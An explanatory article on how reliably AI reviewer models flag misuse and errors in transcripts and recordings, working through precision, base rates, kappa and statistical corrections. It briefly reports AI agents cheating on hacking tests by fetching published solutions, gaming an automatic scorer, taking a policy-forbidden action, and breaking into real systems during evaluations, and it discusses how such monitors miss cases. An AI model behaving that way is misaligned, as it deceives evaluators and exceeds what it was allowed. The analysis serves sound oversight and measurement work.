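# Can AI review of recordings and transcripts be trusted to catch misuse and errors?

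## What does an AI reviewer do, and how is its accuracy measured?

An AI reviewer is an AI model that reads or listens to a record of what people or AI systems said and did, and reports whether it contains misuse or a mistake. Organisations use AI reviewers because records pile up faster than people can read them. Most American police now wear body cameras, and according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), nobody watches the vast majority of the footage. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands and using other software, produce text on a similar scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 attempts by agents at hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

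A recording is stored audio, video or screen capture. A transcript is the written record, which for an agent includes its messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and the results that come back. A reviewer model, which papers also call a judge, monitor, grader or scanner, is the model that checks these records. A flag is its report that a record contains what it was checking for.

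AI reviewers check three broad kinds of records: the work of AI agents, conversations with AI systems, and recorded speech and video. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched transcripts of its own agent tests for cheating. It found OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both 2025 models, looking up published solutions to hacking puzzles that they should have solved themselves. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), reviewer models checked replies to users showing signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes a study of several thousand New York police encounters, in which models tried to pick out the stops that legally require reasonable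 suspicion.

### From record to flag

A two-message chat is enough to show the steps. *LLM Scanner*, part of Meridian Labs' documentation for the open-source review tool Inspect Scout, uses one in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines.

A chat is already text, but speech usually has to be transcribed first. *AI for Research* explains that in the New York study, speech recognition software turned the camera audio into text and other models then analysed that text, including any transcription errors. Some models process the video itself. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, 2026) presents a test set for such models, with the aim of picking out events in police footage for people to look at.

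Next the tool formats the record. It numbers the messages and by default removes the system messages, which are standing instructions from whoever runs the AI system. The user of the tool can also leave out the AI's written reasoning or its tool calls. The formatted text then goes into a prompt, between markers for where the transcript begins and ends, and the prompt asks whether the assistant refused the user's request. It also asks for an explanation that cites message numbers and a last line that answers yes or no. The markers are useful because reviewer models sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

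The reviewer model answers yes, gives its reason and cites the second message. Dubois and colleagues recommend requiring a citation because reviewer models sometimes report things that are plainly not in the transcript, and having to cite the passage reduces these false claims. The citation also shows a human checker where to look. The answer depends on the question asked. It would also be yes if the question were whether the user sought help with a crime, but no if it were whether the assistant gave that help.

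In many systems, the reviewer gives a score as well as a verdict. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models each give a confidence from 1 to 10 for every kind of cheating they find, with a justification and message numbers. The system averages the scores, and CAISI reported the detections that averaged 5 or more. The cut-off score for flagging a record, here 5, is called the threshold.

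Humans do the final check. CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, and NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, advises storing the labels from such checks so they can be reused when the system changes. Checking flagged records reveals false alarms but not missed cases. CAISI acknowledges that it may have missed some, and Dubois and colleagues advise reading a sample of the records the reviewer did not flag.

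### Misuse and error leave different evidence

Misuse here means that someone intends harm or breaks a rule, while an error is something that goes wrong without anyone wanting it to. A reviewer has to look for different things in each case.

A transcript shows the command an agent used to download a published solution, but it may not include the rule that makes the download cheating. In one set of tests, CAISI had left the internet open so that agents could install software they needed, so going online was not itself a breach. Intention is even harder to determine. CAISI describes a test in which GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang. It sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic scorer accepted this as a success. The transcript shows these actions, but a reviewer asked about "cheating" has to interpret whether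 they were a deliberate dodge or a crude attempt at the task.

Some errors are much easier to catch. If a program is missing, the computer prints "command not found", and a simple text search will find every instance without AI. But a wrong figure in a fluent answer looks just like a right one. To catch it, the reviewer needs something to compare the record with, which is one reason CAISI gave its reviewer models the intended solution to each task. Misuse, unlike a mistake, may also involve someone trying to hide it.

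### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose that somebody has 1,000 records and already knows the truth about each. Fifty contain misuse and 950 are innocent, so the base rate, the share of records that really contain misuse, is 5%. The numbers are invented. A reviewer model flags 100 records:

| | Misuse | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
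| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the reviewer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent records that it flags, here 60 of 950, or 6.3%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 100, or 40%.

Here, 60% of the flags are wrong even though the false-positive rate is only 6.3%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent records that the reviewer flags, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Innocent records are so numerous here that even 6.3% of them outnumber the real cases. The rarer the misuse, the larger the share of flags that are wrong.

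If the reviewer gives scores, whoever runs it can move the threshold. The table above might come from a threshold of 5 on a ten-point scale. Here is how the same reviewer, on the same records, might do with others:

| Threshold | Misuse flagged (of 50) | Innocent flagged (of 950) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 190 | 94% | 20% | 20% | 80.7% | 0.27 |
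| 5 | 40 | 60 | 80% | 6.3% | 40% | 93% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 25 | 10 | 50% | 1.1% | 71% | 96.5% | 0.57 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none | 95% | 0 |

Lowering the threshold flags more misuse but also more innocent records, and raising it flags fewer of both. Changing the threshold does not make the reviewer better at telling the two apart. That would take a better model or better instructions, so that its scores separate misuse from innocent records more cleanly. Dubois and colleagues suggest plotting the trade-off across all thresholds and choosing one based on how many missed cases and false alarms are tolerable.

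### How much accuracy is enough depends on the use

A threshold of 3 may be sensible if the aim is to find individual cases and a person will read every flagged record. That person reads 237 records instead of 1,000 and finds 47 of the 50 cases. Four in five flags are wrong, but each wrong flag only adds reading time. The New York police study is aimed at this kind of use, ranking footage by priority for oversight teams.

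Estimating how common a behaviour is makes other demands. AISI, for instance, found that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, a figure that helps to explain a low pass rate whichever attempts they were. In the invented example with a threshold of 5, the reviewer flags 10% of the records when the true share is 5%. An analyst who knows the reviewer's error rates can undo the distortion:

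true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

That gives (0.100 − 0.063) / (0.800 − 0.063), which is 5%. A mediocre reviewer can therefore yield a good estimate if someone has measured its mistakes on similar records. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines AI judges of agents that handle customers' transactions, similarly argues that a measured miss rate should be used to correct the reported quality, not just be reported beside it. However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. Assuming a rate of 5% instead of 6.3% would give an estimate of 6.7% instead of 5%, a third too high. The correction can also make comparisons between groups of records misleading if the reviewer makes more mistakes on one group than on another.

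The most demanding use of an AI reviewer is deciding automatically whether an action may go ahead. Nobody checks the flag before it takes effect, so at a threshold of 5 the system would block 60 innocent actions and let 10 harmful ones through. The reviewer also has to decide before it has seen how the work ends. In AISI's hacking exercises, one agent set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30% of attempts. The provider may well have intended this, since the tasks involved offensive hacking, but it made it harder for AISI, a government institute doing legitimate testing, to measure what the agent could do.

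### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of accuracy is raw agreement, the share of records the reviewer classifies correctly. At a threshold of 5, the reviewer finds four in five cases, and its raw agreement is (40 + 890) / 1,000, or 93%. A reviewer that never flags anything would score higher, at 95%, even though it is useless because it finds no cases.

According to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, Inspect Scout shows raw agreement, a running percentage of answers that match the human labels. The University of Michigan reports that models in the police study told lower-level encounters from more serious stops with roughly 72% to 91% accuracy. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing the mix of encounters. If nine in ten were lower-level, a model could reach 90% by labeling every encounter lower-level.

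Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given the share of records the reviewer flags and the share that contain misuse. In the example, these shares are 10% and 5%. If the flags fell at random, the reviewer would correctly flag 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of records and correctly clear 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, so Pe is 86%. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5. A perfect reviewer gets 1, and the one that never flags gets 0.

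In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three AI judges labelled 10,992 items. Any two of them agreed on about 95% or 96% of the items, but kappa was between 0.75 and 0.79. The psychosis study used kappa because its labels were expected to be lopsided. Kappa against the consensus of human raters was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so a reviewer with a decent overall kappa can still do poorly on a particular criterion.

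Kappa also has problems when real cases are very rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are real cases, and a reviewer misses all ten and flags ten innocent records instead. Raw agreement is 98%, but kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a similar pattern for Gemini-3-Flash, with a kappa of 0.85 on a measure of file reading but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper attributes the low values largely to the rarity of violations, which pushes Pe, the agreement expected by chance, close to 1. That seems only partly reassuring, because with yes-or-no labels kappa falls below zero only if the reviewer flags real cases less often than innocent ones. With a handful of real cases this may be bad luck, but the reviewer still did worse than chance on those records.

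Kappa also doesn't distinguish between missed misuse and false alarms. In the invented table, it is highest at a threshold of 8, where the reviewer misses half the misuse. Recall and the false-positive rate, reported with the actual counts, are more useful for choosing a threshold.

### Where the truth comes from

All these measures only work if someone can first sort the 1,000 records into "misuse" and "innocent". The labels treated as correct, called the ground truth, usually come from people who read the records or from planted cases, where the tester inserts misuse and so knows where it is. The labels on planted cases are certain, but these cases only cover the misuse that the tester thought of.

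How far human labels can be trusted depends on the question. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, one person can check whether an agent produced valid code, but judging whether an output was harmful may take several people because they will disagree. Dubois and colleagues add that raters should ideally not know what the reviewer model answered or what result the researcher hopes for.

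Even a fairly objective label can change when its definition is revised. While testing a reviewer that detects refusals, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents never explicitly refused but gave up and declared the task unsolvable. They widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include this, which changed the correct answer for some of the same transcripts.

Agreement among AI models does not show that their verdicts are correct. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, three AI judges re-examined the work of an earlier AI judge, which had blamed agents for false claims when they were only reporting what a teammate had claimed. When the three judges scored the same way as the earlier one, they largely reproduced its verdicts (kappa 0.71). The paper says that such agreement shows reliability, not validity, and its human labels were still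 pending.

Human labellers also miss cases, which distorts the scores. Suppose that ten of the 60 "false" flags in the first table were real cases that the labellers had overlooked. The reviewer's precision would then be 50%, not 40%, and rechecking the disagreements would reveal the error. Suppose instead that the labellers and the reviewer had both missed ten further cases among the 890. True recall would be 40 out of 60, or 67% instead of 80%, and the error would not be visible in the table. When a behaviour is rare, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people label what it flags. This saves a lot of reading, but the labellers never see the cases that the scanner misses, so the recall they calculate will be too high.

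## How far can flags be trusted when misuse is rare?

In the invented set of 1,000 records, 5% contained misuse and six in ten flags were wrong. Real misuse can be far rarer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that an AI model got into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. When misuse is this rare, a reviewer that correctly clears 99% of innocent records is still wrong about nearly every record it flags.

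### Precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate

Call the base rate p, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. In a set of N records, pN contain misuse, and the reviewer flags pRN of those. The other (1 − p)N records are innocent, and the reviewer flags (1 − p)FN of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

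This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, with the flag as the evidence. Suppose that a million records contain 100 real cases, so that p is 0.01%, and that the reviewer's recall is 90%:

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

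Better recall barely helps. A reviewer that caught all 100 cases at a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. The reason is easier to see in the ratio of true flags to false ones:

true flags / false flags = p / (1 − p) × R / F

Raising recall from 90% to 100% improves this ratio by only a ninth, while cutting F from 1% to 0.01% improves it a hundredfold. Roughly half the flags are right when F is about p × R, which in this example means one false flag for every 11,000 innocent records.

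Recall still matters. If a higher threshold cut F from 1% to 0.01% and halved recall to 45%, precision would rise to 31%, but the reviewer would miss 55 of the 100 cases.

When misuse is rare, it is also easy to read too much into a clean result. With F at 1%, more than 99.99% of unflagged records contain no misuse, but that is barely higher than the 99.99% for all records.

### Intrusion detection had the same problem

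Axelsson made this argument for computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection systems are programs that search computers' activity logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that each day logs a million entries and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten entries. The base rate is therefore about 20 entries in a million, or one in 50,000.

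Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so around 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions.

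He then looked at published tests of detectors from the time. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his example allowed, although a few came close. The comparison is rough because his base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and some of the tests used simulated traffic. But even with ten times as many intrusions as he assumed, a detector would need a false-positive rate as low as about one in 10,000.

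### Good test scores do not carry over

Test sets for AI reviewers usually contain far more misuse or failure than real records do, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. For example, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs on airline and retail tasks, with agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The agents failed in 144 of 165 runs, so flagging every run would have given 87% precision. The detector's measured precision was 97% to 99%.

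The detector caught 63% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The paper calculates that its precision, the share of flagged runs that had actually failed, would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. By the same formula, it would be 0.06% if one in 10,000 did.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids precision-based scores because misuse is common in a benchmark but rare in the world. It instead reports recall while holding the false-positive rate below 10%. That limit is very loose for rare misuse. If one record in 10,000 contains misuse, a reviewer with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 10% has a precision of only about 0.1%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another test of monitors for AI agents, calculates what precision would be at a stated base rate, which seems more useful to someone deciding whether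 to deploy a monitor.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. Pramod and colleagues' benchmark has 583 benign task sequences in its section on harmful requests that a user splits into innocent-looking pieces. Even if a reviewer flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.5% (at 95% confidence), or 5,000 false flags per million innocent records. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 innocent records with no false flags.

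### What Snowflake found in 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data services, has published a count of what its own reviewer's flags turned out to be. The reviewer reads records of AI agents' work and is meant to find users who direct an agent towards hacking or other unauthorised activity. The company went through 610 flagged sessions from its own internal data, comparing the original requests and the agents' actions with evidence of what the users were authorised to do:

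| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8.0% if every unresolved case turned out to be real.

These figures come from Snowflake's own account of a product it is preparing to sell. Snowflake says they do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions, the review criteria were conservative and 26 cases remained unresolved. It also does not say how many sessions the detector read or how many cases it missed, so nobody can calculate its recall or false-positive rate. The low precision is still fairly believable, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its product is wrong.

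Most of the flagged activity was legitimate work that resembled an attack, including defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and analysis of usage data. An engineer testing a server's security may run the same commands as an outsider trying to break in. The difference is whether the engineer had permission, and the evidence may be in an email or work order that the reviewer never sees.

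Snowflake found that neither the technique used nor the model's stated confidence was a good substitute for this context. If so, raising the confidence threshold may not help much, because a reviewer that is confidently wrong about authorised security work will still flag it, while missing some real cases that a lower threshold would have caught.

### What a second review gains

In the example of a million records, the first reviewer, with a false-positive rate of 1%, flags 10,089 records, few enough for a slower or more expensive reviewer to read. Suppose the second reviewer also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 9,999 false flags, so precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. Together, the two reviews do nearly as well as a single review with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but they miss nine more real cases.

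In general, if the two reviewers' recalls are R₁ and R₂ and their false-positive rates are F₁ and F₂, then:

precision after both = pR₁R₂ / (pR₁R₂ + (1 − p)F₁F₂)

Multiplying the rates like this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. That is a strong assumption, because the second reviewer only reads innocent records that have already fooled the first. If they fooled it because they look like attacks, they may well fool the second reviewer too. The gain shrinks quickly as the second reviewer repeats more of the first one's errors:

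| Share of the first reviewer's false flags that the second repeats | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The table keeps the true flags at 81 for simplicity. If the first reviewer mostly catches obvious cases, the second will probably confirm more than 90% of them, so shared judgement can reduce the loss of recall while also reducing the gain in precision.

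Giving the second reviewer information that the first did not have can make their errors less alike. Snowflake describes such a design in a separate account of its detection system. A light model screens every record, and a stronger model then examines the flagged ones with added context, such as people's roles and the scope of the tests they are allowed to run.

In a three-week trial, the system read about 6,000 sessions from staff who attack systems to test them. It initially found risky activity by every participant but raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. Adding context therefore seems to remove many false flags. But the trial doesn't show that the system could catch a tester who went beyond the agreed scope, because a rule that simply exempted testers would also have raised no alerts.

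Snowflake also ran the system on about 12,000 records from ordinary engineering staff. It flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case, in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were doing development work that resembled mapping a network. One confirmed case in three flags is much better than 3.4%, but three flags are too few to estimate precision. The company counts people rather than sessions in this trial and does not say how many took part.

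In regular use, the system reads about 18,000 records a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. Snowflake does not say how many of those flags are correct.

### The cost of false flags, and when they are worth it

If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking the first reviewer's 10,089 flags takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, and finds 90 real cases. If a second reviewer with independent errors screens those flags first, 181 remain, and checking them takes about 30 hours and finds 81 real cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts the team can handle.

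People may stop taking flags seriously long before they run out of time to check them. Axelsson could find no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on research in power stations, paper mills and other plants. It suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm when about half of its warnings are false. He also mentioned an old observation among security specialists that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm during normal operating hours, because staff who are used to false alarms will be less alert.

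*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, the paper proposes policies based on waiting times.

False flags can also harm the people whose records are flagged. Suppose someone runs 1,000 innocent agent sessions a year and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. If false flags fell at random, that person would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. But false flags probably cluster on people whose legitimate work looks suspicious, as the trial with Snowflake's testers suggests. A manager who treated repeated flags as stronger evidence of misuse would then treat security staff most harshly.

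Snowflake says a flag is an input to an investigation, not a conclusion about a person's intent or misconduct. The million-record example supports this. With F at 1%, a flag raises the chance that a record contains misuse from 0.01% to 0.9%. This ninetyfold increase is a good reason to read the record, but if people were punished because of a flag alone, more than 99% of them would be innocent.

The same ninetyfold increase can make flags useful even when their precision is low. At ten minutes per record, a reviewer would need about 1,670 hours to find one case by reading records at random, but only about 19 by reading the flagged ones. Nineteen hours is well worth spending to discover a stolen customer database, but far too long to find an agent that ignored a formatting rule. The calculation also has to include any harm done by checking, such as when a person reads a private conversation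 and finds nothing wrong.

### Counting misuse with an unreliable reviewer

An analyst can correct even unreliable flags to estimate how common misuse is, as in the example of 1,000 records. The formula comes from splitting the flagged share, q, into real cases and false flags:

q = pR + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

This formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a reviewer with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.9% of a large set of records. The estimated true rate is (0.019 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 1.1%, so the raw figure is two-thirds too high.

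As before, the estimate is most sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate:

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 0% |

Suppose the 1% came from a test in which the reviewer flagged five of 500 innocent records. Those counts are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true rate of misuse could be anywhere from zero to about 2%.

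Any published estimate should therefore account for the uncertainty in the reviewer's error rates. *AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian leanings in AI models' answers, does this with a bootstrap, recalculating the corrected estimate on many random resamples of its data, including the human-labelled examples used to estimate the error rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula instead. They write about AI judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the mathematics is the same. In terms of misuse, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

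[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + p²R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)²

Here n is the number of records that only the reviewer has read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of innocent and real cases that people have labelled. Running the reviewer on more records shrinks only the first term. When misuse is rare, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, which depends on how many innocent records people have labelled. People would have to label about 15,000 innocent records to estimate the 1.1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, even if they knew the recall exactly.

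Lee and colleagues tested their corrected confidence intervals in 10,000 simulated repetitions, using a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw figure almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

### Is the reviewer worth using if people label a sample anyway?

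Someone with thousands of human labels could skip the AI reviewer and report how much misuse people found in a random sample. Lee and colleagues examined this alternative on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two AI answers is better. They tried seven AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

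Rare misuse is hard for this method because the true rate is so small that even a low false-positive rate adds a lot of noise. Other methods use the same labels more efficiently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI measures how far off the share of records the reviewer flags is in a labelled sample, then subtracts that error from the share it flags across all records. It does this without estimating recall or the false-positive rate.

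Suppose people label 5,000 randomly chosen records and find misuse in 60, or 1.2%, while the reviewer flags 100 of the same records, or 2.0%. The reviewer overcounts by 0.8 percentage points. If it flags 1.9% of the full set, the PPI estimate of the misuse rate is 1.9% − 0.8%, or 1.1%.

A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the reviewer:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share in all records − flagged share in the sample)

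When λ is 0, the estimate is the human result alone, and when λ is 1, it is the ordinary PPI estimate. The best value of λ depends on how closely the reviewer's flags follow the human labels. For the reviewer in this example, the best λ is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 1.15%.

The variance formulas in the two papers make it possible to compare the methods for this reviewer. The figures below assume 5,000 random records with human labels, a true rate of 1.1% and so many machine-read records that their number no longer matters:

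| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.29 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.38 percentage points |
| PPI | ±0.30 percentage points |
| PPI++ | ±0.23 percentage points |

Only PPI++ gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. With 5,000 labels, it matches the precision of about 8,000. This saving is useful but modest, given that the AI reviewer may have read a million records.

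### When the corrections fail

PPI requires the labelled records to be a random sample of the records it is counting. But a random sample contains few cases when misuse is rare, so researchers often add real or planted ones. Suppose that half of the labelled records contain misuse. People find all of it, giving a rate of 50%, while the reviewer flags 40.5%. PPI then adds the difference of 9.5 percentage points to the 1.9% flagged overall, which gives an estimate of 11.4%, ten times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 1.1%, because recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the mix of cases. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, despite its wider margins of error.

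The Rogan–Gladen correction is reliable only if the reviewer has the same error rates on the labelled records as on the rest. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, and innocent records from one department may look more suspicious than those from another. Suppose two departments each have misuse in 1% of their records, and the reviewer's recall is 80% in both, but its false-positive rate is 1% in the first and 2% in the second. If an analyst measures the error rates in the first department and uses them for both, the corrected estimates are 1.0% and 2.3%, so the second department appears to have more than twice as much misuse even though the true rates are equal.

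Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real data. He had AI judges mark exam answers from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to compare the two models' accuracy. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, R − F was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. The correction divides by R − F, so a value of 0.09 magnifies any error elevenfold. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring R − F separately for each model. For misuse, that would mean labelling some records from every department, agent or period in the comparison.

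That takes a lot of labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a partial remedy when labels are scarce. It limits how bad the judge's error rates can be, which makes the estimate less variable but adds a small bias.

### Measuring rare violations every day

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work, deals with these problems. Every day, an AI model labels a sample of posts, and the company uses the labels to estimate what share of views went to posts that broke a given rule. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. The team therefore writes the model's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching an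 acceptable share of violations.

A purely random sample would contain few violations, so Pinterest picks more of the posts that other models score as risky. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest then weights the posts to correct for the uneven selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much. Posts with low risk scores still have some chance of selection, so the sample can include violations that people would miss if they labeled only what a scanner had flagged.

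The company sends a random part of the sample to human reviewers to keep measuring the model's errors. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels is large enough to look like a real trend. In the 1.9% example, the false-positive rate was more than half of the measured rate, so the correction would be necessary.

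When violations are rare, labelling errors mostly push the measured rate up. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have relabelled the same posts and had experts check the most influential ones. They use the labels only for these measurements, never to take action against a post or user, so a false flag can affect only the statistics.

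## How well do AI reviewers find faults in records of AI agents' work?

The corrections for counting misuse only work if someone has measured the reviewer's recall and false-positive rate. In tests on records of AI agents' work, AI reviewers range from nearly perfect to useless, depending on the question, the model and how much of the record the reviewer sees.

An AI reviewer may have to detect that something went wrong, name the kind of fault, or locate the step where it happened. Most studies test only detection, which is enough for choosing which records a person should read. Fixing the agent also requires knowing what went wrong and where.

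### Telling success from failure

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 records of AI agents using websites, including online shops, forums and office software. Six experts on web agents studied the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and labelled whether each agent reached its goal, risked unwanted side effects or got stuck repeating itself. A second expert also labelled some of the records and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

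The researchers then tested 12 reviewers built on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They mainly measured precision, the share of runs the reviewer called successful that had in fact succeeded. The best reviewer, based on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The worst reached 52.5%.

The share of failed runs that GPT-4o passed as successful depends on how often the agents succeeded, so it was not necessarily three in ten. Given that GPT-4o recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, it passed 18% of the failed runs if a third of all runs were successful, and 36% if half were.

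Precision varied more by kind of task than by model. Five models tested in the same set-up had overall precision between 61.5% and 69.8%, while GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in a business software package and 63.0% on more complex tasks in the same package. A single accuracy figure for a reviewer is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on other work.

The benchmarks' own automatic checks, which use fixed rules, erred in the opposite direction. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of successful runs. A rule written for one expected answer rejects a different answer even when it is equally valid.

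### Forbidden actions in polite conversations

Newer models are better at finding faults, but not by enough to settle whether AI review can be trusted. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both from 2025, and had 2,160 conversations. Each task comes with a written policy and a record of what the database should contain at the end.

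In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The database check fails the run, but the AI reviewer passes it.

The reviewer in the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, read the conversation and the tool calls but not the policy. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the database check, or 92%. When it read a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so running a reviewer again is a poor test of whether it is right. Im cites a similar result from Advani (2026), who studied 9,876 runs from the same benchmark. Given one failed run and one successful run, the reviewers ranked the failed one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

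The database check is not always right either, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the policy prohibited. Im then gave the full conversations to three reviewer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026. The percentages below follow from the study's error figures, which Im weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations:

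| Reviewer | Failed tasks flagged | Good tasks flagged | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no policy | 11% | 2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 23% | 9% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 70% | 23% | 5 |
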